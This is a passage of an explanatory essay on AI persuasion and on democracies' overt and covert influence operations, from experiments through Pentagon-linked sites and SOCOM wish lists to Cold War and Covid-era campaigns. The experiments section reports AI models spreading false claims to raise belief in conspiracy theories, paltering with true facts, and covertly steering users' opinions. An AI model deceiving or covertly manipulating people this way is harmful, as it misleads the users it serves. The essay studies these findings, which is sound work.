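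All this suggests that honest persuaders don't need to hide what they are doing or invent a human speaker. But only 132 people received the warning, which is roughly enough to detect a halving of the effect. A smaller reduction could easily go unnoticed.

Influence operations often exploit breaking news, when less evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking conversations with an AI after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump, which some Democrats thought was fake and some Republicans thought was an inside job. In an earlier preprint of the study, the conversations reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing something else. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life,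 people who had talked to the debunking AI were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event.

All these chatbots were arguing against false beliefs, so none of this shows that truth has an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. The AI had permission to lie in all but one of the set-ups below. Belief is measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

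| Model | False claims when promoting the theory | Rise in belief after promotion | Fall in belief after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
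| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it. There was no control group, but earlier studies had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else. The newer models in the last three rows were broadly similar, though each was somewhat better at either raising or lowering belief. Of those three, Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. This fits the idea that lying more doesn't persuade more, but it is only a hint because the models differ in many other ways.

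The truthfulness instruction cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds, but weakened debunking so little that the difference could be due to chance. Belief rose less partly because in about 15 percent of conversations GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the evidence. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 percent of the standard model's.

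This is the strongest experimental support for restraint. A ban on lying barely hinders someone with a true case, but it greatly hinders someone with a false one. About nine in ten of the theories were false according to the researchers' fact-check, so the debunking AI nearly always had the better evidence. A democracy doesn't always have that advantage. If the frigate really had dumped waste off the port, the navy would have few true things to say in its defence, and lying might well help it in the short run.

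Belief still rose by 4.6 points under the truthfulness instruction. The AI could still leave out context or arrange true facts so that they implied something false, a practice known as paltering. In each of the first two set-ups, promotion raised belief by more than 10 points even among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A government could therefore check every sentence it publishes and still mislead people. To claim that it persuades honestly, it must also check whether the overall impression is true.

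### Where the truth did have an advantage

The same experiments found some differences in favour of the truth. With GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when it debunked a theory, against 7 percent when it promoted one. Corrections also worked. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and had another AI rebut the false claims, and belief fell to almost 6 points below where it had started. But this correction was close to ideal because it came at once, reached everyone, and began with an admission of deceit, and a government correcting a rival's story has none of those advantages.

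The clearest difference was in what people were willing to share. In the experiment with the newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to publish it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by about 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by less than 9 points with any model, and those increases could be due to chance. Perhaps people are more careful about their reputations than about their private opinions. Their reluctance to share would slow a false story that relies on ordinary users to spread it, but it wouldn't stop a state from spreading the story through many accounts of its own.

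In the first two set-ups, however, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it. Three of the four newer models in the experiment promoted the theories when asked. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly refused and argued against them instead, which lowered belief by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a powerful model that resists this kind of request.

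A reputation for honesty might give truthful speakers an advantage over time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about science, logic and probability that had a correct answer. Participants got advice from an AI that was either always right or always wrong. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. When they didn't learn the answer, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the reliable one 38 percent. So honesty gives speakers an advantage when people find out who was right. Few people can check a claim about a distant war, though, the way the townspeople in the port could have the water tested.

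### What happens to 1,000 people

Nearly all of these results come from study participants who had to discuss a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed it. A second group used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the payment. A control group also used a normal chatbot, but finished with a chat about autumn.

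The single open conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by 0.034. The researchers translated these effects into votes on a hypothetical proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month:

- If 1,000 people had the open conversation, about 210 more of them would vote the chatbot's way than without it. The margin of error runs from 169 to 249.
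- If 1,000 people used the chatbot with hidden persuasion for eight weeks, about 10 more would vote its way. The margin of error runs from 16 fewer to 37 more, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

Even the 210 would probably shrink over time. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If changes in opinion on basic income faded at the same rate, about 30 of the 210 would still hold their new view. This estimate is rough because it applies the decay from a British study to an American one.

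The tenfold difference in effect between open and hidden persuasion partly reflects how much each group read about basic income. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never got a message about it, and those who did usually got a sentence or two in a conversation about something else. The open conversation contained about four times as many words on the subject. Users of the hidden-persuasion chatbot were also more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, even though it was instructed to be subtle.

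AI can influence people's behaviour as well as their opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans* included a test with real money, in which an AI persuaded people to give Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, compared with about 7 pence more for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI also led people to sign real petitions. However, signing a petition or making a small donation is a much smaller step than changing a vote.

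### From the laboratory to a foreign public

The main difference between a social media feed and these experiments is that people give a feed little attention. Suppose that 1,000 people see an invitation to talk to a government's chatbot and that one in twenty accepts, which is an invented figure. That gives 50 conversations and, at the rate for open conversation above, about 10 changed votes. People who volunteer for a political conversation may also have firmer opinions than people who are paid to have one. A government could post short messages instead, but these persuade less. In the *Levers* study, a 200-word message moved people about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them about 10. Those participants had been recruited to read the message. On a feed, many people would scroll past it, and others would see a rival's reply directly underneath.

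These results are also hard to apply to censored countries. The experiments took place in the US, the UK, Canada and Poland, where people can look up a claim afterwards and say what they think of it. People who get past a censor may be afraid to discuss politics with a foreign service, or to tell a researcher honestly whether a message changed their minds. But they may also have heard fewer arguments against their government's account, so a true and unfamiliar fact could affect them more than it would a British voter. We can't tell from these experiments which of these matters more.

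The source of the message matters even more to the choice between signed and disguised persuasion. Participants in *Just the Facts* learned that an AI was trying to change their minds, but it belonged to a university study with no obvious stake in the answer. In Cibralic's Latin American case, a signed message would come from a party to the dispute, and readers might dismiss accurate evidence that they would accept from a neutral source. The experiments therefore give a democracy good reason to think it can do without false claims, but much weaker reason to think it can sign true ones without losing part of the audience.

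## How far do democracies already use AI to influence foreign publics?

The US military has faced that trade-off since at least 2008. It usually responds by publishing slanted news and putting the government's name where few readers will look. It has also used fake people and asked companies for AI tools that could produce many more. In the American programmes that outsiders have exposed, though, the uses of AI have been fairly modest, such as generating faces for fake accounts and cheap articles for news sites.

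### From signed websites to fake people

In October 2008, US Special Operations Command advertised for a contractor to build foreign-language news sites. *U.S. Influence Operations* (DiResta and Perrino, 2022) traces the history of the programme, called the Trans-Regional Web Initiative. General Dynamics Information Technology, a large defence company, won the contract and ran ten sites, most of which targeted one region each. Central Asia Online had about 85,000 visitors a month in 2011. The programme's cost rose to $22 million a year, and Congress cut the funding for 2014 after government auditors found unclear results and poor coordination with embassies. Some of the contractors who lost their jobs joined Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

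All ten sites disclosed that the US military was behind them. Roy Revie, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the network, argued that they still deceived people because they looked like ordinary journalism and most readers never open an "about" page (cited in The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations*, 2026). By his standard, even the most open of these programmes was only weakly attributed.

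The sites reappeared under new names in late 2016 and early 2017. Al-Shorfa, for example, became Al-Mashareq. Their "about" pages named US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is responsible for the Middle East, but their social media accounts had no obvious disclosure. Around the same time, a set of accounts with no disclosure at all began promoting American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Twitter and Meta eventually removed well over a hundred of them, and in August 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika described them in the report "Unheard Voice".

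The accounts worked much like those in a Russian or Chinese network. Some used invented identities with AI-generated faces, and others posed as news outlets. They posted a lot of standard pro-American material, but also some wild rumours, such as a claim that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. The vast majority of posts got no more than a handful of likes or retweets.

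It's less clear who ran them. Meta named the United States as the country of origin, and Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as "presumptive" origins. The fake personas linked to CENTCOM's websites, but anyone can link to a website. DiResta and Perrino had no evidence that the same operators ran both the personas and the websites. The Pentagon still took the report seriously. A month later, the Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, then the department's head of policy, had ordered military commands to review their online influence work. A defence official told the paper that commanders "got really excited" when legal barriers to clandestine operations were lifted in 2019, around the start of the accounts' busiest years.

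DiResta, who co-wrote "Unheard Voice", says the review reflected officials' fear that fake people would damage American credibility even when what they posted was true. Brandt, who is outside government, makes the same argument for restraint.

### Buying an audience

The websites that stayed online after the exposure stopped naming CENTCOM. Their "about" pages now describe them as "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government". In April 2026 The Intercept found the same wording on two newer sites, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, both launched in 2023.

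DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, used those two sites to find a network of seven. Their web addresses and page code contained numbered tags, as if someone had built the sites in a series, so she searched for other sites with the same tags. Four of the seven also share a Google tracking container (code that a site's owner uses to measure visitors) with Al-Mashareq, which had openly named CENTCOM as its sponsor. Google's public register of advertisers then showed that GDIT, the contractor from 2009, was running adverts for all seven. The sites cover the Middle East, Latin America, Ukraine, the Indo-Pacific and space.

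This is strong evidence of a common contractor, but weaker evidence about who gives the orders. DiResta cautions that the adverts don't prove which command, if any, assigns or edits the stories.

The network's main accounts on X gathered more than 67 million views. More than 56 million of those went to 227 posts by one outlet, Entorno Diario, which published for Latin America for a little over two years before closing. Its account had a tiny following but averaged about 250,000 views per post, while its English-language counterpart posted similar material and averaged 18. Views of the Spanish posts would jump to hundreds of thousands or millions, then fall back to almost nothing. DiResta found no bot network or friendly influencers that could explain the jumps, and she concludes that someone paid X to promote the posts. This is an inference, because X has no full public archive of adverts,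 but it's hard to think of another explanation that fits.

Paying for adverts is an ordinary commercial practice, and the people who replied to the posts seem to have been real, so the network avoids the staged popularity of the 2022 accounts. But it has attracted little enthusiasm. Pishtaz News had 132 followers on X when The Intercept looked, and many followers of the two Middle Eastern sites appeared to be spam accounts. In fifty days of war, Iran's official accounts posted jokes under their own names and got more than ten times the whole network's views.

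### True facts in a misleading order

DiResta recovered 553 Entorno Diario pages from web archives. About 70 percent of them mentioned China or Chinese entities, and none seemed to portray China's role in the region favorably. She then used two language models and her own reading to check 42 articles that the outlet had promoted on X. Almost all the events, quotations and statistics were accurate. The one major error was confusing a Colombian gang with a Mexican one.

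The distortion came from the selection and arrangement of facts. One article linked the murder of a woman in Bogotá to a Chinese company that was more than two years late in building a hospital nearby. Both the murder and the delay were real, and the delay meant the ambulance had to travel further. But the article implied that the company was to blame for her death, without any evidence that a closer hospital would have saved her. This kind of paltering, or misleading people with true statements, also persisted in the conspiracy experiments despite the instruction to be truthful.

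The audit covers one site out of seven, and only the articles its operators chose to promote. Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News look worse in The Intercept's examples. Al-Fassel described Yemen's Houthi movement as "crippled" and able to offer Iran only "verbal support", and the next day the Houthis fired cruise missiles at Israel. Al-Fassel also condemned Iranian threats against the American University of Beirut without mentioning that they followed repeated US and Israeli strikes on Iranian schools. These examples don't give an error rate either, because a journalist looking for bad articles will find some, but they do show that DiResta's finding for Latin America shouldn't be generalized to the whole network.

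It is also uncertain who wrote the articles. DiResta counted 55 names in the seven sites' bylines and couldn't verify 31 of them. One was the Chinese name of the cartoon cat Garfield. Some may be pseudonyms that real local reporters need for their safety. Al-Fassel also published a video with an Arabic-speaking newsreader who almost never blinks. Two specialists in synthetic media told The Intercept that he was probably AI-generated.

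The replies on X are a rough test of whether the disclosure works. Many users were suspicious. One asked who was paying to promote a post, and another asked Grok, X's chatbot, three times whether Al-Fassel was "Zionist". Two dozen people asked Grok to check Entorno Diario's claims. In the answers DiResta read, Grok assessed the claims one by one without mentioning that the US government paid for the site. Across the network, she found only one user who correctly named the sponsor. Others may have known and kept quiet, but the disclosure does little to inform readers if even suspicious ones miss it.

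### La Tilde

AI plays a larger part in La Tilde, a newer site described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (June 2026). The site publishes in Spanish and English and mixes personal finance advice with praise for American military operations. One article calls the US seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "The Perfect Operation". A small link at the bottom leads to an "about" page with the same wording about US government funding.

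The Intercept cites an unnamed defence official who said that the site belongs to Special Operations Command South, which runs special forces missions in Latin America and the Caribbean. When reporters asked the command about its role, its spokesman replied with the text of the "about" page and declined to say more. US Southern Command, which coordinates American forces in the region more broadly, said that it "does not fund, operate, or have any official association with La Tilde". Both accounts could be true if the special operations headquarters runs the site on its own budget. US government funding is confirmed on the site itself, but the evidence for a link to a particular command is limited to one anonymous official's claim and the spokesman's not denying it.

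The Intercept ran some of the site's articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged several in both languages as partly or wholly machine-written. Such detectors sometimes flag human writing, so the results can't establish whether AI wrote any particular article. The evidence that the site uses AI-generated pictures is stronger. Some image filenames still contain part of the prompt, and one picture of the White House is missing several columns. The site has no bylines, although it says it employs dozens of freelancers.

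Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, called La Tilde "AI all the way down" and thought it lazy. He also pointed out that a military might want to use AI to set up a new outlet, or change an existing one's subject, almost at once. La Tilde's developers have prepared separate versions for seven countries, including Peru and Jamaica, which would take a lot of hiring with human writers. The Intercept gives no audience figures, so its reporting doesn't show whether anyone reads the site.

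### What special forces asked for, and what they got

SOCOM's published requests go much further than its known websites. In October 2022, weeks after news of the Pentagon's review broke, the command added a section on military information support operations (MISO) to a long list of technology it wanted. The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) reproduces the list. SOCOM wanted technology for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns", including a "next generation" of deepfakes. It also wanted a way to take over people's internet-connected devices and learn from them which messages would be well received. SOCOM did not respond to reporters' questions for The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023).

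Two years later, the Joint Special Operations Command, which handles the most secret missions, asked in a 76-page list for invented internet users with identity-card-quality photographs and "selfie" videos. The stated purpose was to gather information from public forums (The Intercept, 2024). Fake users who only read forums gather intelligence without influencing anyone, but the same software would also work for influence operations.

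The most ambitious request dates from 2025. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* reports that SOCOM wanted AI agents that would read online discussion, reply to posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material that friendly messages could then cite. Readers would take the source for independent support, although the same operator had produced both. SOCOM also wanted the agents to be able to get into the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people who try to discredit American messages, and use what they find to target those people. A SOCOM spokesman replied that the command requires people to oversee all its AI and make the decisions, follows US law and doesn't target Americans. The promise of human oversight is hard to reconcile with the request, in which SOCOM argues that people are too slow to do the work. Someone can approve a campaign in advance, but having to approve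 every reply would bring the delay back.

All three documents are wish lists. The first invited companies and universities to submit short proposals for things SOCOM might use within five to seven years, and a commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute also describes it as an attempt to fill future gaps. The documents are good evidence of what the command would like to do, which is troubling enough in the case of "disinformation campaigns", but they don't show that it has done any of it.

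Known purchases are much more modest. In May 2025 Legion Intelligence announced that SOCOM had extended its contract for generative AI on SOCOM's secure networks (Taylor, 2025, *Generative AI contract extended between Legion and USSOCOM for secure network operations*). Staff could use such a system for almost any office task. Aptima, another contractor, won an early-stage research award for software that tracks how narratives spread and how audiences respond to them. Such software would be equally useful for choosing a propaganda message and for detecting someone else's.

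Company announcements would not reveal secret purchases. U.S. Special Operations Command has run a web operations centre for online military information support operations since 2018. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Special Operations Command's Joint Military Information Support Operations* (2023) examined how well the centre serves the military's regional commands, but it is classified. The only examples outsiders have found in use are the AI-generated faces from 2022, Al-Fassel's probably AI-generated newsreader, some illustrations and La Tilde.

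Independent evidence suggests that these ambitions far exceeded the means to achieve them. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, published in July 2025, draws on interviews with experts and a workshop. Its researchers found little investment, no department-wide plan, and separate units buying tools piecemeal, often on one-year contracts. Operators lacked training and computing power. RAND wants the services and SOCOM to make generative AI a priority, but calls it "a tool, not the answer" and mainly expects it to speed up work that influence staff already do, such as studying audiences and drafting messages.

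RAND also mentions Ghost Machine, an Army tool for deceiving enemy soldiers by mimicking them. It differs morally from La Tilde because soldiers in a war are among those Skerker considers morally liable to be deceived.

### Diplomats and psychological operations

In March 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable telling every US embassy and consulate to counter foreign propaganda. Officials confirmed the leaked text to several news outlets (FDD, *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare*, 2026). *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’* (Satter, 2026) reports that diplomats are to "coordinate with interagency partners as appropriate", and that Rubio singled out the Pentagon's "psychological operations", the new official name for military information support operations (MISO).

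The cable doesn't explain what the coordination should involve. It could mean that an embassy warns a military team before the two contradict each other, a step the auditors found missing in the first web programme. It could also mean that diplomats help place military content. The two departments have clashed before, most seriously when military teams used fake accounts to spread doubts about China's Covid vaccine despite diplomats' objections.

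Much of the cable is uncontroversial. Rubio wants embassies to expose hostile campaigns, widen access to information and add context to false posts through X's user-written Community Notes. He also wants them to recruit local influencers and community leaders. Klonick (2026), in *The State Department’s X Directive and the End of Platform Independence*, says these recruits would carry American-funded messages in ways "designed to feel organically local". A Guardian passage quoted in Lawfare describes the approach in similar terms. The practice would be covert if the influencers did not tell their followers who was paying, but neither source says whether they would have to.

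### Other democracies

The evidence on other democracies is more scattered. In 2020 Facebook exposed accounts linked to the French military, but they predate today's language models and don't show whether France has used AI for such work since. The evidence on Britain is Twitter's 2022 label, which gives a presumptive country but no agency, and Meta didn't repeat the label. Frenkel and colleagues reported that groups in Israel had built AI agents for influence campaigns, but these groups aren't necessarily part of the Israeli government.

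None of this evidence is nearly as strong as the contracts, advertising records and page code that make the American sites traceable. That doesn't show that the US does more influence work than its allies, because SOCOM advertises much of what it wants to buy, and a government that kept its requests secret would look more restrained whether or not it was.

### Where the programmes stand on the ladder

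| Programme | Nearest rung | What makes it hard to place |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Regional Web Initiative | Truthful but weakly attributed content | It named the military, so it is close to open counter-messaging |
| "Unheard Voice" accounts | Fake personas | Some spread wild rumours, which is a rung higher |
| The seven-site network | Truthful but weakly attributed content | Misleading articles, unverified bylines and a probable AI newsreader |
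| La Tilde | Truthful but weakly attributed content | Nobody has audited its accuracy |
| SOCOM's wish lists | Fake personas and falsehoods | No public evidence that SOCOM has the tools it asked for |
| The March 2026 cable | Expose and rebut | Influencers might hide who pays them |
| French military-linked accounts | Fake personas | No evidence on current use of AI |

Since 2022, the American influence operations that outsiders have exposed have become less deceptive, shifting from fake people to paid adverts, while SOCOM has asked for increasingly deceptive methods. The review may have changed habits, and the requests may describe only what SOCOM would like to have. It's also possible that the military now hides its fake people better, since advertisers leave records and good fake personas are designed not to.

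The influencers in Rubio's cable don't fit the ladder well. Suppose a government pays a real harbour pilot to share the frigate's true track. He has his own opinions and may believe every word, but if he hides the payment, his followers will be wrong about why he is telling them. His message is then covert even though he and his facts are real, and it would be harder to detect than anything AI has produced for these programmes so far.

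## What happened when democracies ran covert propaganda before?

The CIA paid real people in much the same way for most of the 1950s and 1960s. It secretly funded the National Student Association, which represented American students at meetings abroad, and the Congress for Cultural Freedom, a Paris-based body of anti-communist intellectuals that held conferences and supported magazines in several languages. The Soviet Union was paying for youth festivals and peace congresses, and the CIA wanted credible people to compete with these events. It passed the money through charitable foundations, some of which existed only on paper. Many of the people who spent it did not know where it came from, and they mostly said what they already believed.

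### Students, magazines and a radio station

According to *PANEL TO URGE END OF CIA'S SECRET FUNDS*, a 1967 newspaper report, the CIA set up the hidden channels partly because it feared an outcry in Congress over its work with left-wing groups, even non-communist ones. The secrecy was therefore partly meant to keep Americans from learning about the programme.

The money also spread widely within the United States. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, reported in *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976) that in the mid-1960s CIA money was involved in nearly half the international grants made by American foundations other than the three biggest.

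In 1961 a White House memorandum warned that the groups the CIA subsidised were losing their value as their cover became less convincing. The CIA carried on until the Californian magazine Ramparts exposed the student funding in February 1967. Foreign students now had reason to wonder whether their American friends had been reporting on them, and some of those friends had. Stephen Spender, an editor of the London magazine Encounter, resigned when he learned that the CIA had helped fund it.

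President Johnson appointed a committee under Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior State Department official, and accepted its main recommendation within weeks. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to the President of the Committee on Overseas Voluntary Activities*, agencies had until the end of 1967 to stop all covert support for American educational and voluntary organisations. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA, signed the committee's report, but his *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson* made clear that he worried about announcing such a ban. The ban had gaps. The Church Committee found that the CIA soon told its field offices that they could still work secretly with American companies and fund international organisations based abroad.

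The committee also wanted a way to fund deserving groups openly. In 1983 Congress created the National Endowment for Democracy, which does in public some of what the CIA had done in secret. This suggests that much of the secrecy had been unnecessary, although American politics had changed a good deal by then.

Some of these projects earned respect. Encounter published many of the best writers of its time and kept publishing for more than twenty years after the scandal. But its independence had limits. In 1958 its editors rejected an essay attacking American life that they had previously accepted, and historians still argue about how much the hidden sponsor influenced such decisions.

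Radio Free Europe is better evidence that secretly funded propaganda can work. It began broadcasting to Eastern Europe in 1950 and claimed to be a private charity. To support that story, a campaign called the Crusade for Freedom asked Americans for "truth dollars". These donations covered only a small part of the budget, and the CIA paid most of the rest. The cover story fooled the donors more thoroughly than anyone else. In 1971 a US senator, Clifford Case, publicly described the arrangement, and Congress took over the funding. The station kept its audience. Its listeners can't have been very surprised, because communist newspapers had been calling it a CIA operation for years. Listeners could also check its news against what they saw around them.

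The station did its most serious harm during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Many Hungarians later blamed it for letting them expect Western military help, and an internal review found that a few broadcasts had gone too far. An openly funded station could have made the same mistake, so the episode is stronger evidence against careless broadcasting than against secret funding.

### Briefings, planted news and fake locals

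In 1948 Britain's Labour government set up the Information Research Department, a secret Foreign Office unit, to counter Soviet propaganda. Its staff wrote briefings on communism for journalists, politicians and trade unionists, who could use the facts but couldn't name the source. Much of the material was accurate but selective. Some of the recipients were British, so people in Britain read their own government's unattributed arguments in their newspapers. The government closed the department in 1977, and The Guardian revealed its work in January 1978.

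The details of the worst known episode did not emerge until 2021, when the Observer reported them from declassified files. In 1965, as the Indonesian army and its allies began killing suspected communists, the department's specialists in Singapore produced newsletters that claimed to come from Indonesian patriots and called for the communist party's destruction. At least half a million people died. The army had its own reasons for the massacres, and nobody can say whether the newsletters added to the killing, but British officials wrote them while party members were being murdered.

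The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Influence lasted only a few months. The Defense Department created it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to win support abroad, particularly in Muslim countries. In February 2002 The New York Times reported that the office was considering giving foreign media news items that might be false. Officials denied that they meant to lie, but reporters now had reason to doubt every Pentagon statement, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, closed the office a week after the report. No one has shown that it planted a false story. Rumsfeld said that November that he had given up the name but would keep doing the work.

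In 2005, the US military in Iraq was paying newspapers to print articles written by its own soldiers. A contractor, the Lincoln Group, had the articles translated and placed, and its staff sometimes posed as freelance reporters or advertising executives. The Los Angeles Times exposed the scheme that November. Most of the articles were broadly factual but left out anything that might embarrass the Americans or the Iraqi government. At the same time, American diplomats were paying to train Iraqi journalists in the ethics of a free press. A Pentagon inquiry concluded that the payments to newspapers had been legal. Nobody has produced good evidence that the articles changed Iraqi opinion, but the exposure gave Iraqis a reason to distrust honest articles that favoured the Americans.

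The French accounts in Africa went further by using invented people. According to Brandt, the operation had been running since 2018, and Facebook had never before publicly blamed people linked to a Western democracy for such conduct. The operators wanted to defend French policy against criticism from their Russian rivals, but only about 5,000 accounts followed the French pages when Facebook removed the French and Russian networks in December 2020. Brandt's main complaint is that the two campaigns crowded out real Africans' discussion of their own affairs. Given the small following, that may overstate the harm, but the benefit is also hard to find. France's own foreign ministry had already warned democracies against the temptation of counter-propaganda.

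### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

The US military's campaign against Chinese vaccines is the gravest and best-documented recent case. In the summer of 2020, hundreds of Twitter accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary Filipinos began posting a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". They told readers that Chinese masks and test kits were fake and that a vaccine from China might be rat poison. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (June 2024) traced the campaign to a US military psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida.

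Its planners were responding to real provocations. Chinese officials had suggested without evidence that an American soldier brought the virus to Wuhan, and Chinese intelligence had used fake accounts to promote a similar story about a US Army laboratory. China was also offering masks and vaccines to poorer countries while the US gave Americans priority for its own vaccines. In a July 2020 speech, the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, asked China for early access to its vaccine and said he would not challenge Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. American commanders feared they were losing an ally, and one officer told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud."

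At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected. They argued that a health emergency was the wrong time to spread fear, and one recalled saying that the US was stooping lower than the Chinese. Earlier, an embassy could have blocked the operation. But in 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass diplomats when targeting China or Russia, and Congress had explicitly authorised clandestine influence operations outside war zones.

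US Central Command ran its own version in Central Asia and the Middle East. It posted claims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and were therefore forbidden to Muslims. One image showed a Chinese flag hiding pigs from Muslims waiting for injections. Sinovac, the company whose vaccine the Philippines relied on, said it used no pig products, and many Islamic authorities said a vaccine would be permissible even if it contained them.

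Facebook's staff easily spotted the military's fake accounts and warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020. The military promised to stop its Covid messaging but continued it. Facebook complained again to the new Biden administration, and in spring 2021 the National Security Council ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages. But Reuters found some anti-vaccine posts from as late as April, and other deceptive Covid messages that ran into the summer.

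A senior US defence official confirmed to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in the developing world. The fullest admission came in a document dated 25 June 2024, which neither the US nor the Philippines has published. In it, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), the Defense Department told Manila that it had sent Filipinos messages questioning Sinovac's safety and effectiveness, had made "some missteps", and had stopped in August 2021.

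A Pentagon spokesman then said that, according to an initial review, the US military was "not responsible" for the Philippine posts that Reuters had printed. He wouldn't say whether contractors had written them. If they had, his denial would be compatible with the earlier statement. Reuters identified the Philippine accounts, about 300 of them, by matching them to former officials' descriptions, so it could have misidentified some. The evidence about Central Command is stronger, because Twitter had used internet addresses and browser data to link more than 150 accounts to the command and its contractors in Tampa.

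A Pentagon review that began in late 2021 grew more serious after "Unheard Voice" exposed some of the same accounts in 2022. The Pentagon now requires commanders to work closely with American diplomats in the country they target, and it restricts messages aimed at whole populations. But its audit faulted the main contractor, GDIT, for doing a poor job of hiding the accounts' origin. In February 2024, GDIT won a $493 million contract to continue providing the military with clandestine influence services.

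The campaign has no demonstrated benefit. Openly donating vaccines seems to have worked better. In July 2021, after American donations had begun to arrive, Duterte dropped his threat to end a pact on American troops in the Philippines, and he said publicly that he did so partly out of gratitude for the vaccines.

### Did it stop people getting vaccinated?

Nobody has measured the campaign's effect on vaccination. Reuters couldn't establish how many people saw the posts or whether any died as a result. The Philippine Senate's *Public Hearing of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (2024) lists the campaign's effect among the questions for senators to ask, but gives no figures.

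Few Filipinos were vaccinated at the time of the campaign, but there were other reasons for this. In June 2021, when Duterte was threatening to jail anyone who refused the vaccine, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people had been fully vaccinated. Cho, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Vaccine Hesitancy in the Philippines*, thought a shortage of vaccines was the main obstacle at that stage, although they also found more reluctance there than in neighbouring countries. Many Filipinos had been wary of vaccines since 2017, when it emerged that a new dengue vaccine, already given to more than 800,000 schoolchildren, could make the disease worse in children who had never had it.

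People also had ordinary reasons to doubt Sinovac. For *COVID-19 vaccine brand hesitancy and other challenges to vaccination in the Philippines*, Amit, Pepito and colleagues (2022) interviewed 35 people in mid-2021. One man complained that the company had been slow to publish its trial results and that the health department had at first advised against giving the vaccine to health workers. An American embassy could have raised the missing trial data under its own name. Neither research team could ask about the military's role because it was still secret.

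Polls from 2021 don't establish how much the campaign affected Filipinos' views of vaccines. ABS-CBN's *6 in 10 Filipinos hesitant to get vaccinated vs COVID-19* reported that in March, 52 percent of those willing to be vaccinated preferred Pfizer and 22 percent preferred Sinovac. Weeks later, another pollster let people choose several brands. Manila Bulletin's *Sinovac, Pfizer 'most chosen' vaccine brands among Filipinos* (2021) reported that 39 percent chose Sinovac, the most of any brand, and 32 percent chose Pfizer. The two polls asked different people different questions, so they can't show a trend. Still, it would be odd for Sinovac to top either poll if the campaign had badly damaged its reputation. Manila Bulletin's *More Filipinos willing to get COVID-19 shots* (2021) reported that by late September, 64 percent of adults had been vaccinated or were willing to be, twice the share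 four months earlier.

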